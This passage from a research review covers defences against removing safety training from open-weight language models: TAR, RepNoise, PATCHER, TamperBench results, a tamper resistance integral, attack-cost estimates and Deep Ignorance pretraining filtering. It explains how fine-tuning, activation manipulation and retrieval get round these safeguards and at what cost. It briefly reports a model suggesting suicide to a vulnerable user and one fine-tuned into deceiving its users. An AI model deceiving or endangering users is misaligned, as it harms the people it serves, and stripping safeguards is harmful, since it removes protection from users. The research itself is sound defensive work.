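Anyone who runs the published file unaltered keeps the protection of refusal training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers to two sets of harmful prompts at successive stages of training. The rate fell from 39.0 per cent in the base model to 3.9 per cent in the finished chat model on SORRY-Bench, and from 35.4 to 9.8 per cent on AILuminate. The version that reasons at length before answering was less safe than the chat model, at 7.6 and 15.3 per cent. Most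 of the improvement came from the first stage of fine-tuning on example conversations. Preference training then raised the unsafe rates somewhat, so later stages don't necessarily make a model safer.

Refusal training also benefits people who have no intention of misusing the model. Wang and colleagues found that the GPT-4o version without refusal training gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time before they fine-tuned it on anything harmful, and in one problem area it suggested suicide to a vulnerable user. A person in distress who writes to a chat model is not trying to defeat its safeguards, so it does not matter to that person how easily they can be removed. A company that runs an unmodified open model on its website gives its customers the same protection.

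Refusal training can also give people a reason to remove it, because false refusals obstruct legitimate questions. Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to stop it refusing too much and ends up with one that deceives its users. Developers who keep false refusals rare may therefore preserve more of the safeguard in practice, because fewer well-meaning users will want to train it away.

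## TAR, a method for training models to resist modification

Ordinary safety training prepares a model for the requests it will receive, but not for further training by others. Since 2023, several groups have tried to include such further training in the safety training itself, so that a safeguard stays in the weights when outsiders modify them. The leading early attempt for chat models is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) presented it as the first safeguard to withstand a wide variety of fine-tuning attacks.

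TAR's forerunner was the "self-destructing model" of Peter Henderson and colleagues (2023). Working with BERT, an older language model, they looked for starting weights from which a model would learn a harmful task badly. This approach is called meta-learning because the developer optimises how the model will respond to later training. Meta-learning usually makes a model learn new tasks quickly, but Henderson's group wanted it to learn certain tasks slowly.

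### Training against a simulated modifier

TAR begins with a model that already has a safeguard, which may be easy to remove. To restrict dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct so that its internal representations of text about weapons looked random. They then ran the following loop 750 times.

The training program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on dangerous text for 64 steps, as a malicious modifier would. It measures how well the altered copy handles a sample of dangerous text and calculates which change to the weights would make the copy do worse. It repeats this for several simulated attacks and averages the calculated changes. Next, it calculates which change would best preserve the unattacked model's performance on ordinary text. It then combines this change with the average, shifts the original weights slightly in the resulting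 direction, discards the copies and starts again from the new weights.

An exact calculation would have to trace how a small change in the starting weights affects all 64 steps of an attack, which takes a great deal of computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. Suppose an attack moves one weight from 2 to 5, and the altered copy would be less dangerous if that weight were slightly below 5. TAR then lowers the starting weight to slightly below 2, assuming the next attack will again add 3.

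The whole procedure looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ; D_retain)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated modifier has fine-tuned them, and E is the average over the attacks used in training. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is high when the attacked model does well on D_TR, a set of dangerous texts. L_retain is high when the unattacked model does badly on D_retain, a set of ordinary texts. The two λ values weight the two terms. Tamirisa and colleagues set the first to 4 for biology and cybersecurity and 3 for chemistry, and the second to 1.

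L_retain has two parts, averaged over ordinary texts x:

L_retain = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²]

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next word, h_θ(x) is the model's internal activations on input x, and θ₀ is the weights before the loop began. The second part therefore penalises any change in how the model processes ordinary text, even if its predictions are still correct.

The choice of L_TR made a large difference. Henderson's group had reversed the attacker's goal by making the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the errors rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by rewarding entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when every possible next word is equally likely. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually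 failed at all 64 steps. For a second version of TAR, meant to protect refusals, they used a preference loss that keeps a refusal more likely than a harmful answer after the attack.

### The original tests

Tamirisa and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the multiple-choice test that Dombrowski and colleagues used to measure the safety gap. Guessing scores 25 per cent on this test. They attacked each defended model in up to 26 ways, varying the data, learning rate, batch size and type of fine-tuning. The attacks ran for 500 steps by default, compared with 64 steps for the attacks used in training. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge.

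| Correct answers (%) | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| RMU, before attacks | 31.2 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
| RMU, average after attacks | 64.9 | 46.0 | 42.2 |
| TAR, before attacks | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR, average after attacks | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |

Both methods appear to remove the knowledge, but the attacks restored most of it with RMU, while the average score with TAR stayed close to chance. TAR also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. In the biology version, that score fell from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent.

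The refusal version gave much less protection. After five kinds of fine-tuning, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time against the TAR model and 72.5 per cent against the ordinary chat model. TAR also lowered the model's rating for conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that even the knowledge version was weaker against adapters and against some learning rates not used in training. They expected later work to fix such gaps easily, since they had patched individual ones.

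### Repeating the same attacks

Xiangyu Qi, who led the 2023 experiments on losing refusals by accident, tested TAR with a group from Princeton and Google in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). The group also tested RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. They mostly used the kinds of attack that each defence's inventors claimed it could withstand.

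They ran three of the original attacks on TAR's biology model five times each with the original code, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the data and other chance elements. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third recovered a score of about 45 per cent. In the reruns, the best of the five attempts exceeded 60 per cent for all three attacks, close to the undefended model's score. The published figures lay within the range of the reruns, so they had not been misreported, but came from a single run that happened to favour the defence. RepNoise failed in the same way. At two of the three learning rates, the best of five attacks made it almost as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat.

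Qi and colleagues then investigated why some attacks on TAR failed. At the start of those attacks, the model's errors jumped, which led to corrections to the weights so large that they probably damaged the model. Fine-tuning that began with smaller corrections avoided the jump and consistently recovered the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen the entropy loss to avoid a defence that works only in the first few steps, yet the published model seems to have depended on one. Anyone whose training software starts with small corrections by default would bypass this defence, even without knowing about it.

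The reporting of results also favoured the defence. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined gave an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same data set with different settings. Only two used adapters, and both succeeded. An average can hide such successes. If 26 attacks left a model at 27 per cent and two restored it to 65, the average would be 29.7 per cent, which looks like successful protection, but a modifier would use one of the two attacks that work.

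The format of the test questions could also make the results misleading. The first published TAR model scored about 25 per cent on the biology test in its standard format. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in an ordinary chat format and read the full answers, the model scored above 45 per cent without any fine-tuning. The second published version did not have this weakness, but it was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

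In another experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the biology model only on text that TAR's designers had selected for the model to retain. This text should not teach a model anything about weapons, but the model recovered most of its score on dangerous biology. RepNoise largely lost its effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. If a model regains knowledge after training on unrelated text, that knowledge must still have been in the weights. Both defences aimed to reduce the model's capability but mostly made it harder to reach, which is closer to what refusal training does.

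The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, but the revised version claims resistance to hundreds. The revised version also acknowledges discussions with Qi and several of his co-authors.

### Other defences under the same attacks

TamperBench made it possible to compare TAR with other defences under the same attacks. Hossain and colleagues focused on what they call alignment-stage defences, which a developer builds in before release. Defences that intervene during or after fine-tuning require control over the modifier's training, so they are of little use for a downloadable model.

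In an early version of their paper, Hossain and colleagues considered Triplet the most promising of these defences. It trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless text far apart. In the revised version, they rate the same defence, apparently renamed CRL, less highly. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the CRL model averaged a harmfulness score of 0.26, against 0.35 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After malicious fine-tuning, both averaged 0.85. CRL preserved the model's general ability and may protect somewhat against fine-tuning that weakens safety by accident.

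TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, more than any other defence. But even before tampering, the TAR-trained model answered only about 18 per cent of the general test questions correctly, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported a much smaller loss on an easier test of general knowledge.

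These figures are for models that the defences' inventors published. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. Under malicious attacks on the two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the methods, including CRL, left the average within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, ruined the Llama models' general ability and still left their averages at 0.70 or higher. TAR reduced the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

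The defences may have failed because their settings did not suit these models. To check this, Hossain and colleagues tuned two of them against a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which 2 per cent of the examples were harmful. Tuning helped considerably in some cases. Booster, a defence that makes a model less sensitive to harmful data, brought Qwen3-8B's score down from 0.56 to 0.07 under the weaker attack. But under the full-strength attack, every version scored at least 0.82.

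Longer simulated attacks might produce better defences, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a way to afford them. TAR has to simulate new attacks for every small adjustment of the weights. The new method, PATCHER, runs one long attack, records the total change δ that it made to the weights, and reuses δ for many adjustments. At each one it minimises

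α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

where L is the model's loss on safe answers and α sets the balance between the attacked weights, θ + δ, and the weights as released, θ. The training thus rewards a model for giving safe answers both before and after the attack.

In the main experiment, which used the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the results depended heavily on the attacker's data. After fine-tuning on one harmful data set, the PATCHER model complied with 18.2 per cent of the requests in a safety test, compared with 56.0 per cent for a model with ordinary training on safe answers and 91.2 per cent for a TAR model. After fine-tuning on a different data set, the PATCHER model complied with 71.4 per cent of the same requests, only slightly less than the 76.1 per cent for ordinary training. PATCHER's developers reported these figures themselves, as TAR's developers did with its first figures.

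### Changes that need no retraining

All of these defences try to stop fine-tuning, but someone who runs a model on their own computer can also change its behaviour without any training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested safeguards against such methods. Some of these methods manipulate the text the model receives, and others manipulate its internal representations while it runs. Both need far fewer resources than fine-tuning.

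The study covered three open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, a small model called SafeLM whose developers had built safety into its pretraining, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard added. Harmful answers increased substantially, and the safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning remained brittle. The study therefore recommends that developers test prompts, internal representations and weights separately before release.

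This result affects how to interpret a tamper-resistance score. Tamirisa and colleagues excluded prompt-based attacks from their tests, which is reasonable for a research project. But someone trying to misuse a model has options besides fine-tuning, and a safeguard that makes fine-tuning harder adds little protection if an easier attack still works.

### The tamper resistance integral

Most studies test a model before an attack and again at the end. This can miss a real difference, because one model may lose its safeguard after 50 steps and another after 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose testing at regular intervals and combining the results in a single number, the tamper resistance integral:

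TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

Here t is the number of fine-tuning steps so far and T is the length of the attack. Safety is the share of questions about dangerous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. Because the formula multiplies the two, a safe model with little capability still scores low. The sign ∫ means the area under the curve of this product over time. The published values are all below 1, which suggests that Dahlgren and Muhamed count the whole attack as one unit of time.

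In an example with invented numbers, models A and B both keep a capability of 0.6 throughout a 500-step attack but lose their safety at different times.

| Invented example: safety after … steps | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The product is 0.42 while a model is safe (0.7 × 0.6) and 0.18 afterwards (0.3 × 0.6). Each interval counts for a fifth of the attack, and its height is the average of the products at its two ends. Model A has four intervals at 0.42 and one at 0.30, so its integral is (4 × 0.42 + 0.30) / 5 = 0.396. Model B has one interval at 0.30 and four at 0.18, which gives 0.204. The two models would have scored the same if they had been tested only at the start and end of the attack.

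Dahlgren and Muhamed compared eleven real models. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence, had the highest integral, 0.358, and the TAR version of Llama 3 had the lowest, about 0.15. TAR scored far higher than Phi-3-Mini on safety, averaging 0.917 over the attack, but averaged only 0.144 on capability. Guessing on questions with four options would be wrong 75 per cent of the time, giving a safety of 0.75, a capability of 0.25 and a higher integral than TAR's, about 0.19. The TAR model therefore answered fewer questions correctly than guessing would on both the safety and capability tests. It probably often failed to give a recognisable answer, in line with the formatting errors that Hossain and colleagues noticed.

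Small differences in the ranking mean little, since each test had only 100 questions. Latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs a model's internal activations during training, scored 0.321, while the undefended comparison model scored 0.316. The comparison also isn't exact, because the undefended model was a slightly newer Llama. A more basic limitation is that the integral averages over time, while the modifier of model A can continue to step 500 and then use the result indefinitely. The integral therefore measures how long a safeguard delays an attack, and whether that delay matters depends on what each step costs.

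### Raising the price of an attack

The main argument for imperfect defences is that they could still stop most attackers by making an attack too expensive. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker won't spend a significant fraction of what it cost to pretrain the model, because anyone with that much computing power could train their own model without safeguards.

*tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates how much a safeguard would have to cost to break. By its estimate, the best safeguard so far, the data filtering described in the next section, has resisted about $200 worth of fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion weights. Computing also gets cheaper. If only hardware improves, by a factor of 1.4 a year, the cost of an attack falls by a factor of 2.7 in three years. To keep out someone with $10,000 for that long,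 a safeguard would have to cost about $27,000 to break today. If training methods keep improving as well, for a combined factor of 4.2 a year, the cost of an attack falls by a factor of 74, and the safeguard would have to cost more than $700,000 to break today.

Larger models might be more expensive to attack. The essay assumes that the cost C follows

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^k

where N is the model's number of weights and C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ weights. The exponent k determines how fast the cost rises with size. Starting from $200 at 7 billion weights, k = 1 gives $20,000 for a model with 700 billion, which is still below the lower target. The essay's author knew of no published measurement of k. It may even be less than 1, because larger models need fewer examples to learn something and can reconstruct missing knowledge from related facts.

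Qi and colleagues worry that a defence tested mainly against attacks like those used in its training can score well and create false confidence. They don't require a safeguard to be unbreakable, and they compare it to a household safe. Some safes are rated to resist an expert with a specified set of common tools for fifteen minutes, and the rating is useful because buyers know its limits. Qi and colleagues accept that TAR may make attacks harder in some cases, and that a defence against careless modification alone would be progress, provided its developers claim no more than that.

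Those who value the cost barrier should accept as evidence the cost of the cheapest attack outsiders have found, including attacks without retraining. They would also need to show that this cost exceeds the budgets of the people they want to stop, and for how long. Qi and colleagues ask for a precise statement of which modifications a defence covers, followed by attacks designed to break it. They want these attacks repeated with different random seeds and scored on several measures, with the worst result counting for more than the average. TAR meets neither set of requirements. The two sets are compatible, since five runs of an attack cost at most five times as much as one, and a single run is cheap.

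The two positions differ on a defence that stops most attacks but leaves open one method that takes little effort. In a footnote, Qi and colleagues grant that such a defence might be valuable because it makes attacks harder on average, although it would not improve worst-case security. Its value against attackers depends on whether they learn from each other. If each had to find the easy method alone, many would give up, but with a published recipe or an uploaded copy of the modified model, they wouldn't need to look for it. The defence would still help people who fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes and never look for a way around it. CRL's lower score after harmless fine-tuning is modest evidence that a developer can give these users some protection.

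## Deep Ignorance, an experiment in leaving out dangerous knowledge

TAR aims to block access to weapons knowledge that a model has already learned. A developer can also remove the relevant text from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach for knowledge related to biological weapons. They wanted the model's stable core to lack the capability altogether. The team works at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and at the UK AI Security Institute.

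### Deleting text before training

The filter has two stages. The first searches every document for 6,178 specialised terms. To compile the list, O'Brien and colleagues gave a language model about 15,000 research papers on threat-related biology and had it pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data. About 92 per cent of the web documents did. In the second stage, a classifier, which is a small language model, estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain threat-related knowledge, and the filter deletes those that score above a threshold.

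The filter needs little computation because most documents never reach the classifier. Building and running both stages took an estimated 2.62 × 10²⁰ calculations, or 0.83 per cent of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train one model.

The word list deletes far too much when used alone. On a test set of research papers, it caught 98 per cent of the threat-related ones, but only 58 per cent of the papers it flagged were threat-related. O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model classify a sample of about 75,000 flagged web pages, and it labelled only about 11 per cent as threat-related. The list includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies", which any medical website might use. The list flagged 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. If the sample is representative, about 30 million of these were harmless.

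It is less clear how much the list misses. The 98 per cent comes mainly from research papers, and the list had already flagged all the web pages in the test. A threat-related page without the specialised terms would pass the first stage and never reach the classifier.

### Training and testing the models

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of selected material with a high share of science. For the filtered models, they used some documents twice to reach the same total. Training one model took about five days on 128 graphics processors, and the computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000.

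For the "strong filter" model, the researchers deleted every document that the word list flagged. For the "weak filter" model, they did the same with the web text but used both filtering stages on the selected material. This removed about 5 per cent of the selected material instead of 9. They compared these models with an unfiltered model and two versions of it that had defences added after training. One defence was circuit breaking, which trains adapters to scramble the model's internal activations on threat-related text. The other combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. They left out TAR because it takes a lot of computation and damages general ability.

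O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, but first had to fix it because some answers were too easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, and three other language models scored between 50 and 55 per cent without being shown the questions. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly, which left 868. They also built a second test of 1,076 questions in which the model isn't shown the four options together. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on both tests.

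| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Answers scored separately (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

General ability here is the average score on four standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. The weak-filter model's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Without LAMBADA, the weak-filter and unfiltered models are within 0.2 percentage points of each other, and the strong-filter model is less than a point behind. Filtering had little effect on general ability, and there is no good reason to think it helped.

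The filtered models scored close to chance on the second test but nine or ten points above chance on the multiple-choice test, perhaps because some of the remaining questions can still be answered by good guessing. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the unfiltered and weak-filter models on nearly 100,000 harmless multiple-choice documents, to check whether the filtered models were simply less used to the format. Both models' scores rose by about two points, so the gap between them reflects missing knowledge.

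The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary open-weight model of similar size, scored 64.6 per cent on the multiple-choice test and 46.3 per cent on the other. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a small model. It also points to a practical limit, since somebody who wants the missing knowledge can download another developer's unfiltered model.

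### The fine-tuning attacks

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the dangerous knowledge they had left out. They fine-tuned each model on 24,453 threat-related papers for two full passes, about 305 million tokens in total, and up to 10,000 steps. Two of the four attacks on each model changed all the weights, and the other two trained an adapter. The data strongly favored the attacks because it included the papers from which the test questions came.

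The filtered models withstood this training better than any of the others. Defences added after the initial training failed more than ten times sooner. This is consistent with Casper and colleagues' finding that the best earlier method lasted several hundred steps in independent tests. Only one attack worked better on the filtered models than on a rival, the circuit-breaking model with latent adversarial training. It manipulated the models' internal activations during the multiple-choice test, without changing their weights.

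Resistance for 10,000 steps does not mean the knowledge stays out permanently. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) write in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that recovering the lost performance takes at most 10,000 steps. They estimate that one such attack costs about $50, for ten hours on a single processor. The Effective Altruism Forum essay discussed in the last section gave about $200, which is closer to the price of all four attacks together. The main attacks may also have been slightly weaker than possible. In a side experiment, O'Brien and colleagues found that starting with smaller corrections, the same change that had broken TAR, made fine-tuning a little more effective.

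O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much and that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. They expect the training data to be harder to obtain. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and it is a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material. The strength of this argument depends on the subject. The papers in the attack set came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so much of the expense lay in selecting them, and if someone shares the selection, others don't have to repeat that work. Unpublished practical know-how would be much harder to collect.

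### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

A modifier can remove a trained refusal by changing just one general behavior, which is much the same for every harmful request. That is why Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples, and why those examples didn't have to contain any of the information the model then gave out.

Facts don't carry over in this way. A model trained on a paper about how one virus enters a cell learns little about how to grow another, so someone modifying the model to be broadly knowledgeable has to supply text on each subject. The amount of training needed therefore depends on how much the model has to learn, whereas the amount needed to remove a refusal depends only on how firmly the developer trained it.

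O'Brien and colleagues repeated their attacks with Wikipedia articles in place of the threat-related papers. Circuit breaking soon stopped working and the model's biology scores recovered, which means that circuit breaking, like TAR, had hidden the knowledge without removing it. The filtered models' scores did not change.

This also makes filtering useful to people who modify models for ordinary reasons. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents won't bring back dangerous biology knowledge by accident, unless those documents contain it.

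O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information in place of the deleted facts. They had another model rewrite the threat-related papers with errors, then added these versions to the last phase of training. This was not clearly better than filtering alone, and on some tests the models' scores went up. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

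### Supplying the knowledge from outside

A filtered model can still use information it receives while running. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each answered in the abstract of a threat-related paper. In the closed-book version the model saw only the question, and in the open-book version it also saw the abstract. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, about as well as the unfiltered one. They had learned reading comprehension from the rest of their training data, and the abstract supplied the facts. A search tool can find such an abstract without the user's help, so the variable periphery can supply knowledge that the core lacks without any change to the published file.

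Circuit breaking did prevent the open-book answers, because it disrupts the processing of threat-related text wherever the text comes from. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to a filtered model, the model resisted open-book questions and fine-tuning separately, but the protection failed when they fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstracts. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues still listed a tamper-resistant defence against retrieval as an unsolved problem.

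How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the search. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can give a model a search tool can use the tool themselves, so the model may contribute little. But a model can read hundreds of papers and combine them, which a novice can't easily do. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web for answers in their field more effectively than non-experts, and suggest that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model might choose worse search terms or miss an error in a protocol. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. The open-book experiment didn't test it either, because the researchers gave each model the right abstract.

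### Which kinds of harm filtering suits

Casper and colleagues found that filtering can build lasting safeguards when developers remove an entire field of science or engineering, but not when they target simple tendencies such as toxicity, or some narrower scientific topics. Casper and O'Brien are the two researchers listed first on both that paper and Deep Ignorance. Filtering's success also seems to depend on how a developer carries it out, since it was ineffective in gpt-oss, a release preceded by worst-case fine-tuning.

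Toxicity, unlike virology, needs no special information. A model can insult someone with words learned from harmless text, so deleting insults from the training data doesn't remove the ability. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with two 1.7-billion-weight chat models from another group, one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the other, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt containing several examples of harmful answers. Other researchers have suggested that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this may be true of propensities but not of precise technical knowledge.

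A narrow topic is also hard to remove because the model can learn most of it from neighbouring topics. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers had left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells. According to *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, fine-tuning on a small set of related viruses restored the ability to handle the excluded type in 50 steps and less than an hour on one processor.

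Hacking is the most important unsettled case. Casper and colleagues ask whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity. An engineer who repairs a flaw has to understand how an attacker would exploit it, and much of the skill is general programming. A filter could delete descriptions of particular attacks, but a model that can reason about code might find the flaws anyway. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove so much programming text that the model would lose much of its value. Virology knowledge is easier to separate because few people outside the field need it.

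In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) removed cybersecurity knowledge from a model with 800 million weights. But they defined the subject by research papers, left general code in the training data, and measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers. Their result shows that knowledge of the cybersecurity literature can be separated from a model's other knowledge. To find out whether the practical skill can be separated too, researchers would need to test a model by having it try to break into a computer system.

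### Later experiments and larger models

Several groups have since tested filtering on other models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting only the medical words and phrases inside them. When they deleted whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation, and this fell to one seven-thousandth when they deleted only words and phrases. Both methods had more effect in larger models.

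The advantage over defences added after training was less consistent. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, the knowledge-removal method that had failed in TAR's original tests. Undoing whole-document filtering took 1.5 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing RMU, while undoing the finer method took 13 times as much. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found whole-document filtering slightly easier to undo than RMU. They also tested their own method, which filters out medical documents and, at regular intervals during pretraining, adjusts the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting some of them.

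The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion weights. The first three columns of figures show how much worse the model was at predicting correct answers than an unfiltered model. The last column shows how many tokens of medical text a modifier needed to restore the model's predictions of such text to the unfiltered level.

| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine | Tokens to undo (millions) |
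|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 |
| Word-and-phrase filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 |
| RMU, after training | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 |
| DETER | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 |

In *Deep Ignorance*, whole-document filtering withstood more than ten times as much further training as rival methods, but here it came last. Differences in model size, subject and rival methods make it hard to isolate the cause. One plausible cause is how recovery was measured. A model can become better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, which takes little training, whereas the tests in *Deep Ignorance* required it to choose correct answers. Medicine is also so common in ordinary text that a filter leaves plenty of it behind. The tenfold advantage may therefore not hold for every subject. Although DETER raised the amount of training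 text needed for recovery twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens, that is only about 0.01 per cent of the text used in pretraining.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models that predict protein sequences. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and misuse could help someone design a dangerous virus. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. Larger unfiltered models were better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but the filtered models gained only about a third as much from added size. Both kinds improved equally on other proteins. Fine-tuning on viral proteins restored the lost ability and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that filtering in biological models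 slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them.

These experiments give a first indication of how the price of an attack grows with model size. The last section left open the exponent k, which determines how steeply the price rises. In Maiwald and colleagues' models, recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 units of computation at 650 million weights and 14 to 24 at 3 billion, which puts k between about 0.7 and 1.2. Glarou and Jaggi's figures from 113 million to 1 billion weights imply a k of about 0.9 for whole-document filtering and about 1.8 for DETER, though the largest DETER model used a milder setting. With k near 1, an attack that costs $50 on a model with 7 billion weights would cost about $5,000 on one with 700 billion. This extrapolates far beyond the models tested, but it suggests that size alone won't make ordinary filtering expensive to undo.

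Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might protect less well in very large models, which could learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that slip through a filter or from a handful of examples in a prompt. In models of up to 3 billion weights, however, filtering becomes more effective as size increases. The warning could still be right if that trend reverses at some larger size, which is why Rathi and Radford call for tests on models with more than 7 billion weights.

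### The cost to biologists

Filtering withholds knowledge from everyone, including people with a good reason to ask. In Glarou and Jaggi's results, filtering out whole documents on medicine damaged knowledge of biology about a third as much as knowledge of medicine, although the aim was to keep biology. RMU and word-and-phrase filtering did more damage to biology in absolute terms. A developer also has to decide how broadly to define the forbidden subject. In experiments on removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared a filter for biology alone with a strict one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

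O'Brien and colleagues' general tests would barely detect such losses. Only a small part of the tests covers biology, at high-school and college level, and a vaccine researcher needs to know much more than that. The terms on the word list, such as "memory B cells" and "viral evolution", are everyday terms in vaccine research.

Biologists can restore some of the missing knowledge by giving the model the papers they are working on or by fine-tuning it on their own collection. An attacker could do the same, so the easier it is for legitimate users to restore the knowledge, the less the filter protects. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who thinks the data should remain available to legitimate researchers but not to anonymous users. Requiring approval for access would let a virologist restore what the model lacks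 and make it harder for a stranger to do so, but only if the data is not already public.

Another possibility is to put the knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove. Roland and colleagues add small modules to each layer, one for each sensitive subject. During pretraining, text on virology always updates the virology module and updates the shared weights only some of the time. The output of a layer is then

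h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + …

where h_in is the input to the layer, E₁ is the shared part, and each further E is a module. Setting a module's m to 0 switches it off. With the modules off, the model performed about as well as one trained on filtered data, in tests with up to 5 billion weights. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well, but the attack was small, with roughly half a million tokens per subject.

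This makes the core more like Baldwin's modular computer. Anyone who downloads the model could switch a disabled module back on, so the developer has to delete the module from the file before release. The developer could keep the complete version on its own servers for approved biologists, but they would have to send the company their questions and unpublished data, which people who download a model often want to avoid.

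## gpt-oss, a release preceded by worst-case fine-tuning

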